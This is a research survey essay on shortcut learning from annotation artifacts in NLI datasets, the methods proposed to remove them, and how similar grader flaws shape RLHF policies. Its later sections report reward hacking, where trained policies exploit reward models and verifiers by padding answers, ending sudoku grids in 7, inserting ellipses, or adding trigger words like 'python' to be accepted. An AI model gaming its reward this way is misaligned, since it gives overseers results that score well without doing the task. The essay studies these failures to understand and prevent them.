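AFLite chooses which examples to delete without anyone first having to identify the artifacts. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced it, fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the dataset's 53,000 examples, used this model to turn the other 47,000 into vectors, and discarded the 6,000. AFLite then trains linear classifiers on random subsets of the vectors and tests each classifier on the rest. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applied the method to questions about the order of events, used 20 rounds and deleted every example that the classifiers got right more than 80% of the time.

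*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) claims that AFLite can remove examples with biases nobody had identified, whereas earlier methods for NLI targeted known ones. But the linear classifiers AFLite uses can't distinguish examples with artifacts from ones that are simply easy, so Gururangan and colleagues' concern that filtering could remove real inferences still applies.

Gardner and colleagues tested another kind of filtering, which kept only the SNLI examples that an earlier study had classed as "ambiguous", meaning that a model's confidence in their labels fluctuated during training. Far fewer words failed the statistical test in these examples than in a random sample of the same size, and the improvement included weak clues as well as strong ones. Still, Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word. Filtering could remove almost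 every use of a word like "nobody", which nearly always appears with the contradiction label.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes some count for more. Zhang and colleagues gave each example the weight

w = 1 / P(y | h)

where P(y | h) is the probability of the example's label y given only its hypothesis h. In the example with "no", each contradiction gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and each neutral or entailed pair gets 1 / 0.1 = 10. All three labels then have a total weight of 100, so the word no longer predicts anything.

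In practice, P has to come from a model. Zhang and colleagues used BERT, splitting the data into ten parts and estimating P for each part with a model trained on the other nine. An estimate close to zero produces a huge weight, so they added a smoothing term ε:

w = 1 / ((1 − ε) · P(y | h) + ε)

If P is 0.001, the weight is 1,000 without smoothing and about 91 with ε = 0.01. As ε grows, the weights become more equal and the method removes less of the bias. Without smoothing, hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the weighted data scored an AUC slightly below 0.5 on their own datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to imprecise estimates of P, which reversed the clues' association with the labels.

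The table shows DIIN's accuracy at the values of ε that brought hypothesis-only classifiers closest to random guessing (0.01 for SNLI and 0.02 for MultiNLI). The hard pairs come from the test set of the dataset that DIIN trained on.

| Tested on | Trained on SNLI | SNLI, weighted | Trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.0% | 78.9% | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | 62.0% | 54.5% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
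| SICK | 52.1% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| JOCI | 45.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 48.6% |
| Hard pairs | 73.8% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 62.2% |

The only large gain is on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, whose clues are misleading on JOCI. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other gains to better learning of meaning, but the gains on SICK are only about half a point, and accuracy on MultiNLI's hard pairs fell by four points. A model that had learned to make real inferences instead of using the clues should have done better on those pairs. With ε at 0.1, the gains on SICK and JOCI were a little larger and the losses smaller, but much of the bias remained.

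### Training alongside a biased model

In 2019, two teams independently proposed letting a weak model use the shortcut so that the main model doesn't need to. He and colleagues was one. The other was Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Both first train a biased model on the suspected clues alone and then freeze it. During the main model's training, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the products to add up to 1:

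p̂(label) ∝ p(label) · b(label)

Here p comes from the main model and b from the biased one. The loss depends on p̂, but training changes only the main model, which is used without the biased one at test time.

In the example with "no", the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8. If the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third, p̂ for contradiction is also 0.8. Each of the 80 contradictions then pushes the main model towards "contradiction" by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each of the 20 other pairs pushes it away by 0.8. The net push is 80 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.8 = 0, so these pairs don't train the main model to link "no" to contradiction. In ordinary training, the net push would be 80 × 2/3 − 20 × 1/3, or about 47.

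The last row of the first table shows the results of this method. BERT improved greatly on the non-entailed HANS pairs, did better on the entailed ones too, and lost less than three points on MultiNLI. DAM, an older model, dropped from 72.2% to 58.8% on MultiNLI and reached only 27.1% on the non-entailed pairs. DAM ignores word order, so it can't detect a swapped subject and object and could hardly replace the shortcut with the right rule. BERT could, which fits McCoy and colleagues' view that BERT already had the information it needed.

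Even BERT didn't become robust in general. He et al. also tested it on pairs to which other researchers had added "false is not true", an irrelevant phrase containing a negation. BERT's F1 score on the entailed pairs was 2.4 after ordinary training and at most 17.9 after He et al.'s training method.

Clark and colleagues found that the main model can overcorrect. They added a token to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the pairs this token matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. A second token at the end showed whether the first was random, but the biased model could see only the first. The main model learned to compensate for the biased model's mistakes in the random pairs by lowering the probability of whichever label the first token suggested. It gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the 33% that an unbiased model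 would have given.

Clark and colleagues removed the overcorrection by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example. On question answering, however, the main model mostly set this weight close to zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty for low weights. The F1 score rose from 42.5 to 51.8 on SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence, but fell from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary SQuAD.

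These figures are probably optimistic. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, because they had no other data with a similar shift. Their best biased model also ignored pronouns and numbers when matching sentences to questions, because they knew that the misleading sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. Without this adjustment, the score was 48.3. On HANS, where they reported high variation between runs, multiplying the probabilities raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, but giving less weight to the pairs that the biased model got right raised it to 69.2%.

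### Predicting the premise

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, turned the task around. They trained a model to write the premise, given the hypothesis and a label. To classify a pair, they calculate how probable its premise is under each of the three labels and choose the label that makes it most probable. By Bayes' rule,

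P(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ P(premise | label, hypothesis) · P(label | hypothesis)

The last term is the hypothesis-only clue. Setting it to one third for every label removes the clue by construction.

The method eliminated the accuracy gap between ordinary and hard test pairs, but it lowered accuracy on both. With BART, it scored 70.8% on all SNLI test pairs and 73.2% on the hard ones, where bias doesn't help, compared with 90.8% and 81.0% for an ordinary classifier. Asael and colleagues point out that the model must learn to predict every word of the premise, though people who explained SNLI labels highlighted fewer than 21% of the premise's words as relevant.

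Training the same model further as a classifier brought back some bias and much of the accuracy. The retrained model reached 86.3% on SNLI's test set and 82.2% on the hard pairs, the latter about a point above the ordinary classifier. Asael and colleagues say that these models match or surpass ordinary ones on hard pairs, but on MultiNLI the retrained model scored 76.5%, against 78.8% for the ordinary classifier.

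### Editing examples and collecting new ones

Dataset builders can also change an example slightly and label it again. Suppose a word goes with label 1 in a share p of its uses, and editors leave the word in place but change something else that flips the label in a fraction s of cases. In the edited examples, the word goes with label 1 in a share

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If p is 66.7% and s is one half, the result is 50%. If every edit flips the label, the result is 33.3%, so the word is as strong a clue as before, but for the other label. Gardner and colleagues reach the same condition in a more general proof, and advise editors to flip the label about half the time. Their proof assumes that the choice of words to edit is unrelated to whether the label changes, and they caution that people's edits can't fully satisfy this assumption.

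The results of two existing sets of edits fit this advice. In BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median flip rate per word was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions failed the statistical test. Editors of IMDb film reviews flipped the label every time, and the word clues were as strong after the edits as before. Training on the original and edited reviews together would balance the words that editors left alone, but it would not balance pairs such as "amazing" and "awful" that editors swapped to change the label.

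Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried to avoid workers' writing habits by having them only label sentence pairs. One method searched news text or Wikipedia for similar sentences. The other found sentences in other languages' Wikipedias that matched English ones and machine-translated them into English. For comparison, workers also wrote hypotheses as in MultiNLI. Each method had the same budget, enough for about 3,000 written pairs or more than 6,000 labeled ones.

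The negation clues disappeared, but word overlap became a much stronger clue to the label. In the written news pairs, the two sentences shared 23.5% of their words when the label was entailment and about 18% otherwise. In the pairs found by searching the news, the figures were 46.6% and about 22%. Vania and colleagues suspect that this stronger clue hurt the models they trained on the data.

Vania and colleagues call their results clearly negative. Across nine NLI test sets, RoBERTa models trained on news pairs averaged 56.6% when the hypotheses were written and 52.8% when they were found by search. Training on translated pairs gave 48.7%. But for Wikipedia, searching did as well as writing (53.8% and 53.6%). The stronger evidence comes from training models on the pairs before training them on five other language tasks. RoBERTa's average score on those tasks changed by less than a point with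 either written set and fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points with the others. BERT improved by about the same small amount with every dataset. Vania and colleagues also cite a separate 2020 study in which four changes meant to help workers write faster or more creatively failed to improve the data.

### What a method has to know in advance

These methods require different amounts of prior knowledge. He and colleagues chose the features for their most effective biased model because earlier work had identified word overlap and negation as clues. The hypothesis-only versions of reweighting and the generative approach require knowing only that the clue is somewhere in the hypothesis. AFLite needs only a weak model that can find the clue, but what counts as an artifact then depends on that model.

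Some shortcuts are hard to isolate even when people know about them. For example, systems that automatically score language learners' speech can reward length. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) notes that many existing corrections work only if the shortcut is an explicit input that developers can remove, reweight or penalize.

General-purpose penalties on a model's weights don't avoid the problem. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) used synthetic data with a known right answer and found that such penalties work when the shortcut is correlated only with concepts the developers have identified, but fail when it is also correlated with unknown ones. A model trained with L1, a common penalty that favors using few features, put all its weight on the shortcut because the shortcut carried about as much information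 as two unknown concepts together.

Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, lists it as an open problem. Corrections cover only some of the shortcuts in real data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual test, accuracy on data without the known shortcut, doesn't show whether the model has learned the task or switched to a different shortcut. It also notes that it is still unclear how to remove shortcuts from models that are pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned for a task, as today's language models are.

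Training data alone can't show which clue is the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that two different accounts of how the data arose can fit the same training set but imply that different features will stay reliable. In an extreme case tested by He and colleagues, a word added to each SNLI hypothesis gave the correct label in every training example. The biased model then made no errors for the main model to learn from, and all the models they tested could only guess once the word became random. They conclude that in such cases developers need other information, such as new examples in which the clue is wrong.

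## From raters' habits to a trained policy

Nearly every model described so far judges text that somebody else wrote. In RLHF, a policy also writes new responses for the reward model to score. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) mentions the artifacts in NLI data in discussing whether reward models learn the right features. The comparison is close for the reward model, which also learns from human labels. It is weaker for the policy, because the NLI studies had no model that wrote text to be scored.

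### The crowd worker and the policy

| Dataset case | Counterpart in RLHF | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | Reward model | NLI labels were mostly right, but raters' choices can be wrong |
| A clue such as "nobody" | A feature of the response, such as length | A classifier only reads the clue, but a policy can add it |
| Worker who writes to a requested label | Policy that writes for a reward | The worker got instructions and an example, not a score for each attempt |
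| Workers who checked the labels | Raters | The checkers could only confirm or overrule a label, but raters' choices become the reward |

The first row matters most for shared errors. SNLI's labels are mostly correct even on pairs with artifacts, so a model that does the task properly has almost no training loss. But suppose that raters comparing two equally good answers tend to choose the one with an extra paragraph of padding. A reward model that counted words would predict those choices better than one that judged the answers properly, so training would favor the shortcut.

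Singhal and colleagues compare the NLI classifier with the reward model, but not the crowd worker with the policy, which is in some ways the better comparison. An SNLI worker had to write a sentence that other people would give the requested label, and an easy one like "The man is sleeping" was enough. A policy also has to write something that will get a certain verdict, and many responses will do. The grader's job of reading and judging finished text is closer to that of the workers who checked SNLI's labels.

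If this comparison is right, SNLI's artifacts are mainly evidence about how writers behave when their target is easy to satisfy, and only weak evidence about mistakes that raters share. The comparison has limits, because SNLI's workers got no score after each sentence and so couldn't learn by trial and error. Many of them probably just followed the example in the instructions. A policy gets a score for every attempt, over thousands of updates, so it has far more opportunity to learn what scores well.

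### What a small bonus does

For a single prompt, with β for the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model, the training objective that Liu and colleagues give is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y, π(y) is the policy's probability, and r(y) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical. To find the maximum, set the derivative for each π(y) to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. Then r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response, which gives

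π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses end with a needless summary, the reward model adds 0.5 for it, and responses with and without a summary otherwise earn the same reward. With β at 0.25, the factor is e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. The responses with a summary then have a weight of 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48, against 0.8 for the rest, so they make up 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%, of the policy's output.

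A bonus of 0.5 corresponds to a mild preference. Under the usual assumption about raters' choices, it means that they pick the response with the summary 62% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. A classifier trained on a word with a 62–38 lean would make mistakes on some of the exceptions, but the word would not become any more common in the texts it reads. The policy's output changes, and how much depends on the penalty and on how common the feature was at the start:

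| Share of responses with the feature at the start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

Under the formula, if the starting model never produces a feature, the trained model never will either, however large the feature's bonus. Liu and colleagues note that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common training algorithm, only approximates the ideal end point that the formula describes.

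### Three sources of false rewards

Experiments with real policies have produced larger shifts than these. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) uses sudoku for some of its experiments because a program can check every answer. The policy saw the first part of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. Its reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid.

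Labeling mistakes that always go the same way can lead to false rewards. Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labeled valid. Of the grids labeled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of ordinary test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid test grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8. About 85% of the policy's grids then ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid.

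The formula above doesn't fully explain this result. A model that only imitated the grids labeled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly, and correct grids earned high rewards too. A policy that started from that model and reached the ideal end point would still have produced mostly correct grids. Ending a grid in 7 was probably easier to learn, since it works for any puzzle.

A reward model can also learn errors from a biased sample in which every label is right. Experts had marked the errors in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each word was free of errors. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses. A translation policy rewarded with these predictions put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, never rose above 21.0,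 compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run the policy favored the word "conduct", which is rare in the data but almost always free of errors there. It wrote, for example, that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus.

The ellipses are the closest counterpart to an annotation artifact in these experiments. Checking the experts' marks one by one would turn up few errors, as would checking the SNLI pairs that contain "nobody". The damage came when a model used those marks to guide its writing.

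The remaining source is text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Pang and colleagues rewarded a summarizer with a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two or fewer. In the dataset case, McCoy and colleagues had to construct HANS to find sentences on which the shortcuts failed. A policy reaches such text on its own, because training moves it towards whatever scores well.

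A stronger KL penalty is the standard precaution, but Pang and colleagues still found repetitive translations with a large one. They also cite Gao and others, who found that a larger penalty didn't lead to better outputs for a given distance from the starting model. They say it is effective to have people label the policy's latest outputs and to update the reward model, as long as there is money for enough rounds.

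### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied case in ordinary preference data. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. For Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. RLCD has no raters. A program generated both responses in each pair, for example by adding a request for unhelpful output to the prompt for the worse one. RLCD is an elicited dataset in the same sense as SNLI, because the label came before the text.

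| Data | Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. On WebGPT almost nothing remained, so nearly all of the policy's improvement came from writing more. (Stack's figure may be high because its responses were already close to the length limit.)

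WebGPT's data shows the smallest preference for longer responses, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. One likely reason is that the reward model learned little else, since it predicted only 61.5% of the human choices correctly, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that their confidence stayed near zero on most examples. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response. Length is also a far more widely available cue than a word like "sleeping" in SNLI, because two responses almost always differ in length.

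Longer answers can be more informative, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. To see how much length alone could do, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

This length-based reward is highest when the response has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues had language models that imitate human raters compare the trained policies with the starting model. Policies trained on the length reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while those trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges' own preference for long answers may explain some of these wins but can't explain all of them, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept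 the length-trained policies from padding with repetition and pushed them to add description instead.

Removing the length bias from the preference data had mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and beat the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT the new reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. RLCD's better and worse responses come from different prompts, so they may differ in many ways that correlate with length, much as SNLI's contradictions differ from its entailments in more than one word.

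Later results show that policies don't always write longer answers after reinforcement learning. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation under several graders. With GPT-5 as the grader, the average response grew by 33% for Llama 3.1 and 37% for Qwen3. With Skywork-Critic, a smaller model that writes a justification for each judgment, it shrank by 30% and 35%. With some other reward models, responses grew longer for one model and shorter for the other. The longer responses were not all padding, because Qwen3's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 32% to 92% with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 also judged the final conversation results, so its higher marks there don't show whether the longer answers were better.

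Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalizing length directly shortened a policy's responses as intended but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. This resembles the "Whac-a-Mole" effect in classifiers, but it is harder to detect because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, while the policy trains on responses of its own. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a switch to another bias can all look the same on the fixed set, even to someone who knows the true reward of every response in it.

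### Scoring a response without its prompt

The exact counterpart of a hypothesis-only classifier would be a reward model trained on responses without their prompts. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, so the caption alone does not predict the label. Likewise, both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt alone does not predict the winner. Any accuracy above chance in a response-only model would therefore have to come from the responses.

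The rule "choose the longer response" is a crude model of this kind. In the table above, it is 5.7 to 13.1 points more accurate than chance. Singhal and colleagues' full reward models are 11.5 to 30 points more accurate than chance on the same three datasets, so a rule that ignores the prompt and the response's wording gets nearly half of their advantage. The comparison is rough because the rule's figures describe the preference data, while the reward models' figures come from evaluation. A trained response-only model could presumably also use tone, formatting and word choice.

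Singhal and colleagues also tried to make the reward model use the prompt by adding pairs in which a prompt's own rejected response counts as better than a random response to another prompt. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy didn't drop. Policies trained with this reward model wrote WebGPT responses of 139 tokens instead of 230, but their RLCD responses got longer and lost more often to those of the standard policy.

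In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six widely available trained reward models and rescored each response with a fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", in place of the real prompt. With the real prompts, 34% to 64% of the variation in scores on the HelpSteer2 dataset was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt, compared with about zero in the human ratings. Much of this variation between prompts remained under the fixed instruction. The part that remained must come from the responses themselves, which share a subject and perhaps a style when they answer the same question.

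The same substitution removed most of the models' agreement with people about which prompts had received good responses. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, the correlation between the average model score and the average human rating of a prompt's responses was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompt, and between −0.03 and 0.15 without it. These reward models evidently used the prompt, and their scores based on the responses alone were of little use for identifying which prompts had received good ones. But a policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and a correlation of averages across prompts doesn't show how well a response-only model would predict those comparisons. Training such a model and comparing its accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model would be a more direct test.

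Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, built a training signal on a similar idea. A decoder reconstructs a representation of the prompt's intent from the answer alone, and the size of its error influences the reward model's training. A padded or flattering passage that would suit any prompt helps the decoder little. When they used the decoder to choose between candidates, it picked the shorter and less flattering one 87.7% of the time. This shows that the signal counteracts the known biases toward length and flattery, though an answer can be on topic and still be wrong.

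Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from raters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on the outputs of eight language models for 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the outputs of the model they were built from, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Hiring different raters would not remove this preference, because it comes from the pretrained model.

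### An entailment classifier as the grader

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) connects the two sides of the comparison by using an NLI model to compute the reward. The policy summarizes a news article in one sentence. The classifier takes the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to entailment. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a summarizer trained by supervised learning. The classifier was trained on ANLI, a newer NLI dataset than SNLI and MultiNLI.

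Three people also judged each of 100 summaries per method on whether its article supported everything in it. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

| Training | Summaries the classifier accepts | Ratings that find the summary supported | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
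| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

Roit and colleagues say that the gap between the classifier's scores and the raters' demonstrates that the policy's summaries inherit biases from the NLI training data. The gap is weak evidence for this. It was already 37 points before reinforcement learning, and afterwards it was 38 points with the weaker penalty and 44 with the stronger one. A policy that had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would have raised the classifier's score much more than the raters', but with the weaker penalty the two rose almost equally. The gap mostly shows that the classifier was more lenient than the raters, who were told to answer "No" for any slight deviation.

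There is better evidence that the policy kept errors the classifier couldn't detect. In 39 of the 100 summaries from the weaker-penalty policy, most raters found something the article didn't support. In 28 of these, the error was a small invention, usually a name, number, place or role. The classifier had accepted most of these inventions, so the reward gave the policy no reason to remove them. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been, but the article didn't mention it, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on its own knowledge as well as on the article.

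The policy may also have used word overlap, the shortcut that HANS exposed in NLI models. The share of a summary's words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. However, a summarizer that stops inventing details will also use more of the article's words. Roit and colleagues interpret the rise this way, and they found little sign of copied passages.

The clearest link to the NLI datasets is in how the summaries changed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, nearly always to entailment. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the offense for which police had arrested two people. In 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". SNLI's workers had produced entailed hypotheses in the same two ways, by deleting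 words and by using more general ones, such as "outdoors" for "beach". Roit and colleagues don't draw this parallel, and the policy need not have picked up the habit from annotators, since leaving things out is the easiest way to avoid claiming too much.

For the largest model this did little harm. Raters found that its summaries captured the main point more often than the supervised model's (78% against 62%) and were more often concise (61% against 35%). A model with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings, cut its summaries to about half the length of the reference summaries. Pang and colleagues' summarizer wrote even shorter ones, only two tokens long. The researchers point out that such summaries technically do follow from the articles, so a more accurate entailment classifier would have accepted them too. The reward was right about entailment but did not require a summary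 to tell the reader anything.

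## Random and systematic errors in the reward

The bonus in the previous section was simple because the reward model added the same amount every time the feature appeared. Real graders also misread answers, follow faulty answer keys and have tastes that other graders don't share. How much such a mistake changes the policy depends more on what triggers it than on how often it happens.

### Four kinds of error

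In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response once we know whether the response is correct, and systematic otherwise. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and split systematic errors by whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Counting the quirks of individual graders separately gives four kinds of error.

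| Error | Example | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A rater clicks the wrong button | Slower learning |
| Idiosyncratic | One rater in fifty dislikes bulleted lists | Little, unless the policy can tell when that rater is grading |
| Shared, and the policy can trigger it | Every grader accepts any answer that contains a certain word | The policy produces the word |
| Shared, but the policy can't trigger it | The answer key is wrong for some questions | Lower accuracy, without a trick to repeat |

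Most of the experiments use a verifier, an automatic checker that gives a response a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Because one verifier usually grades every response, its quirks act as shared errors that no other grader offsets.

### Eight answers to one prompt

Verifiers usually work with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The size of the push depends on the response's advantage:

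advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers and the grader gives each of them 0.5. If the grader adds 0.2 to all eight, the mean also rises by 0.2, so every answer is still average and training favors none of them. If four of the answers contain a bulleted list and only those get the extra 0.2, the mean rises by 0.1. The answers with lists are then 0.1 above the mean and the others are 0.1 below it, so training makes lists more common.

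Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. The standard deviation here is 0.1, so the advantages become +1 and −1, and a bonus of 0.02 would have the same effect. (Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division.) The bonus matters less when the answers also differ in quality. If four of the eight answers are correct and earn 1 before the bonus, the others earn 0, and two answers in each group have lists, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.18 with a list and 0.78 without one.

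"Correlated errors" can therefore mean errors that are the same for all the responses to a prompt, which cancel, or errors that graders all make whenever a response has some feature, whose effects on the policy add up across prompts. The claim that shared grader errors shape a policy is about the second kind.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how alike the errors are within a group. Xin had Qwen2.5-1.5B write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and scored them with rule-based verifiers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such answers are worth

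8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

independent ones. Xin considers this a problem because people often justify the group mean by arguing that averaging over several responses dampens individual errors, which requires the errors to be independent. But the part of an error that all eight responses share also drops out when the mean is subtracted. With rewards of 0 and 1, the main cost is lost information. If a verifier rejects all the correct answers to a question because of their format, the whole group scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. Xin didn't train a policy on these rewards, and notes that some of the correlation may just reflect that some prompts are harder than others.

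An experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarize, suggests that errors shared by a whole group do less damage than errors in individual responses. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of training without errors, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that in many groups the answers are all right or all wrong. In Xin's data, about two thirds of the groups had eight identical rewards. Reversing all eight leaves them identical, but reversing one reward in a group of eight wrong answers gives a wrong answer an advantage of about 2.6.

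### How random errors wash out

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, worked out what random errors do to the average reward. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

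a + (1 − a − b) · c

If wrong answers are rewarded at rate a and correct answers go unrewarded at rate b, with both rates at 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a, and the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If a and b add up to 1, the reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and if they add up to more than 1, training favors wrong answers.

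Some results fit this well. In a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi include, training on correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 4.82% to 75.85%. With the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of 0.2 between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers, the model still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where the gap is zero, it didn't learn.

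However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula still gives a gap of 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. If training stops too early, the loss from slower learning becomes permanent, and the KL penalty can keep the policy below the level it would otherwise reach.

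Cai and colleagues also use the formula to correct the rewards. They replace each reward r with (r − a) / (1 − a − b), which turns a 1 into 1.33 and a 0 into −0.33 in the example above, so correct answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. The corrected reward has to replace the group-relative score, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo the correction. The method also requires knowing both error rates, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often depend on the content of the response, contrary to the formula's assumption.

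### Errors the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They had models add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can check the answers perfectly, so they could introduce errors into the verifier on purpose and still measure how often the model was right. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with 256 responses per step and four responses per question. The table shows how often each trained model solved new problems in one attempt.

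| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
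| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

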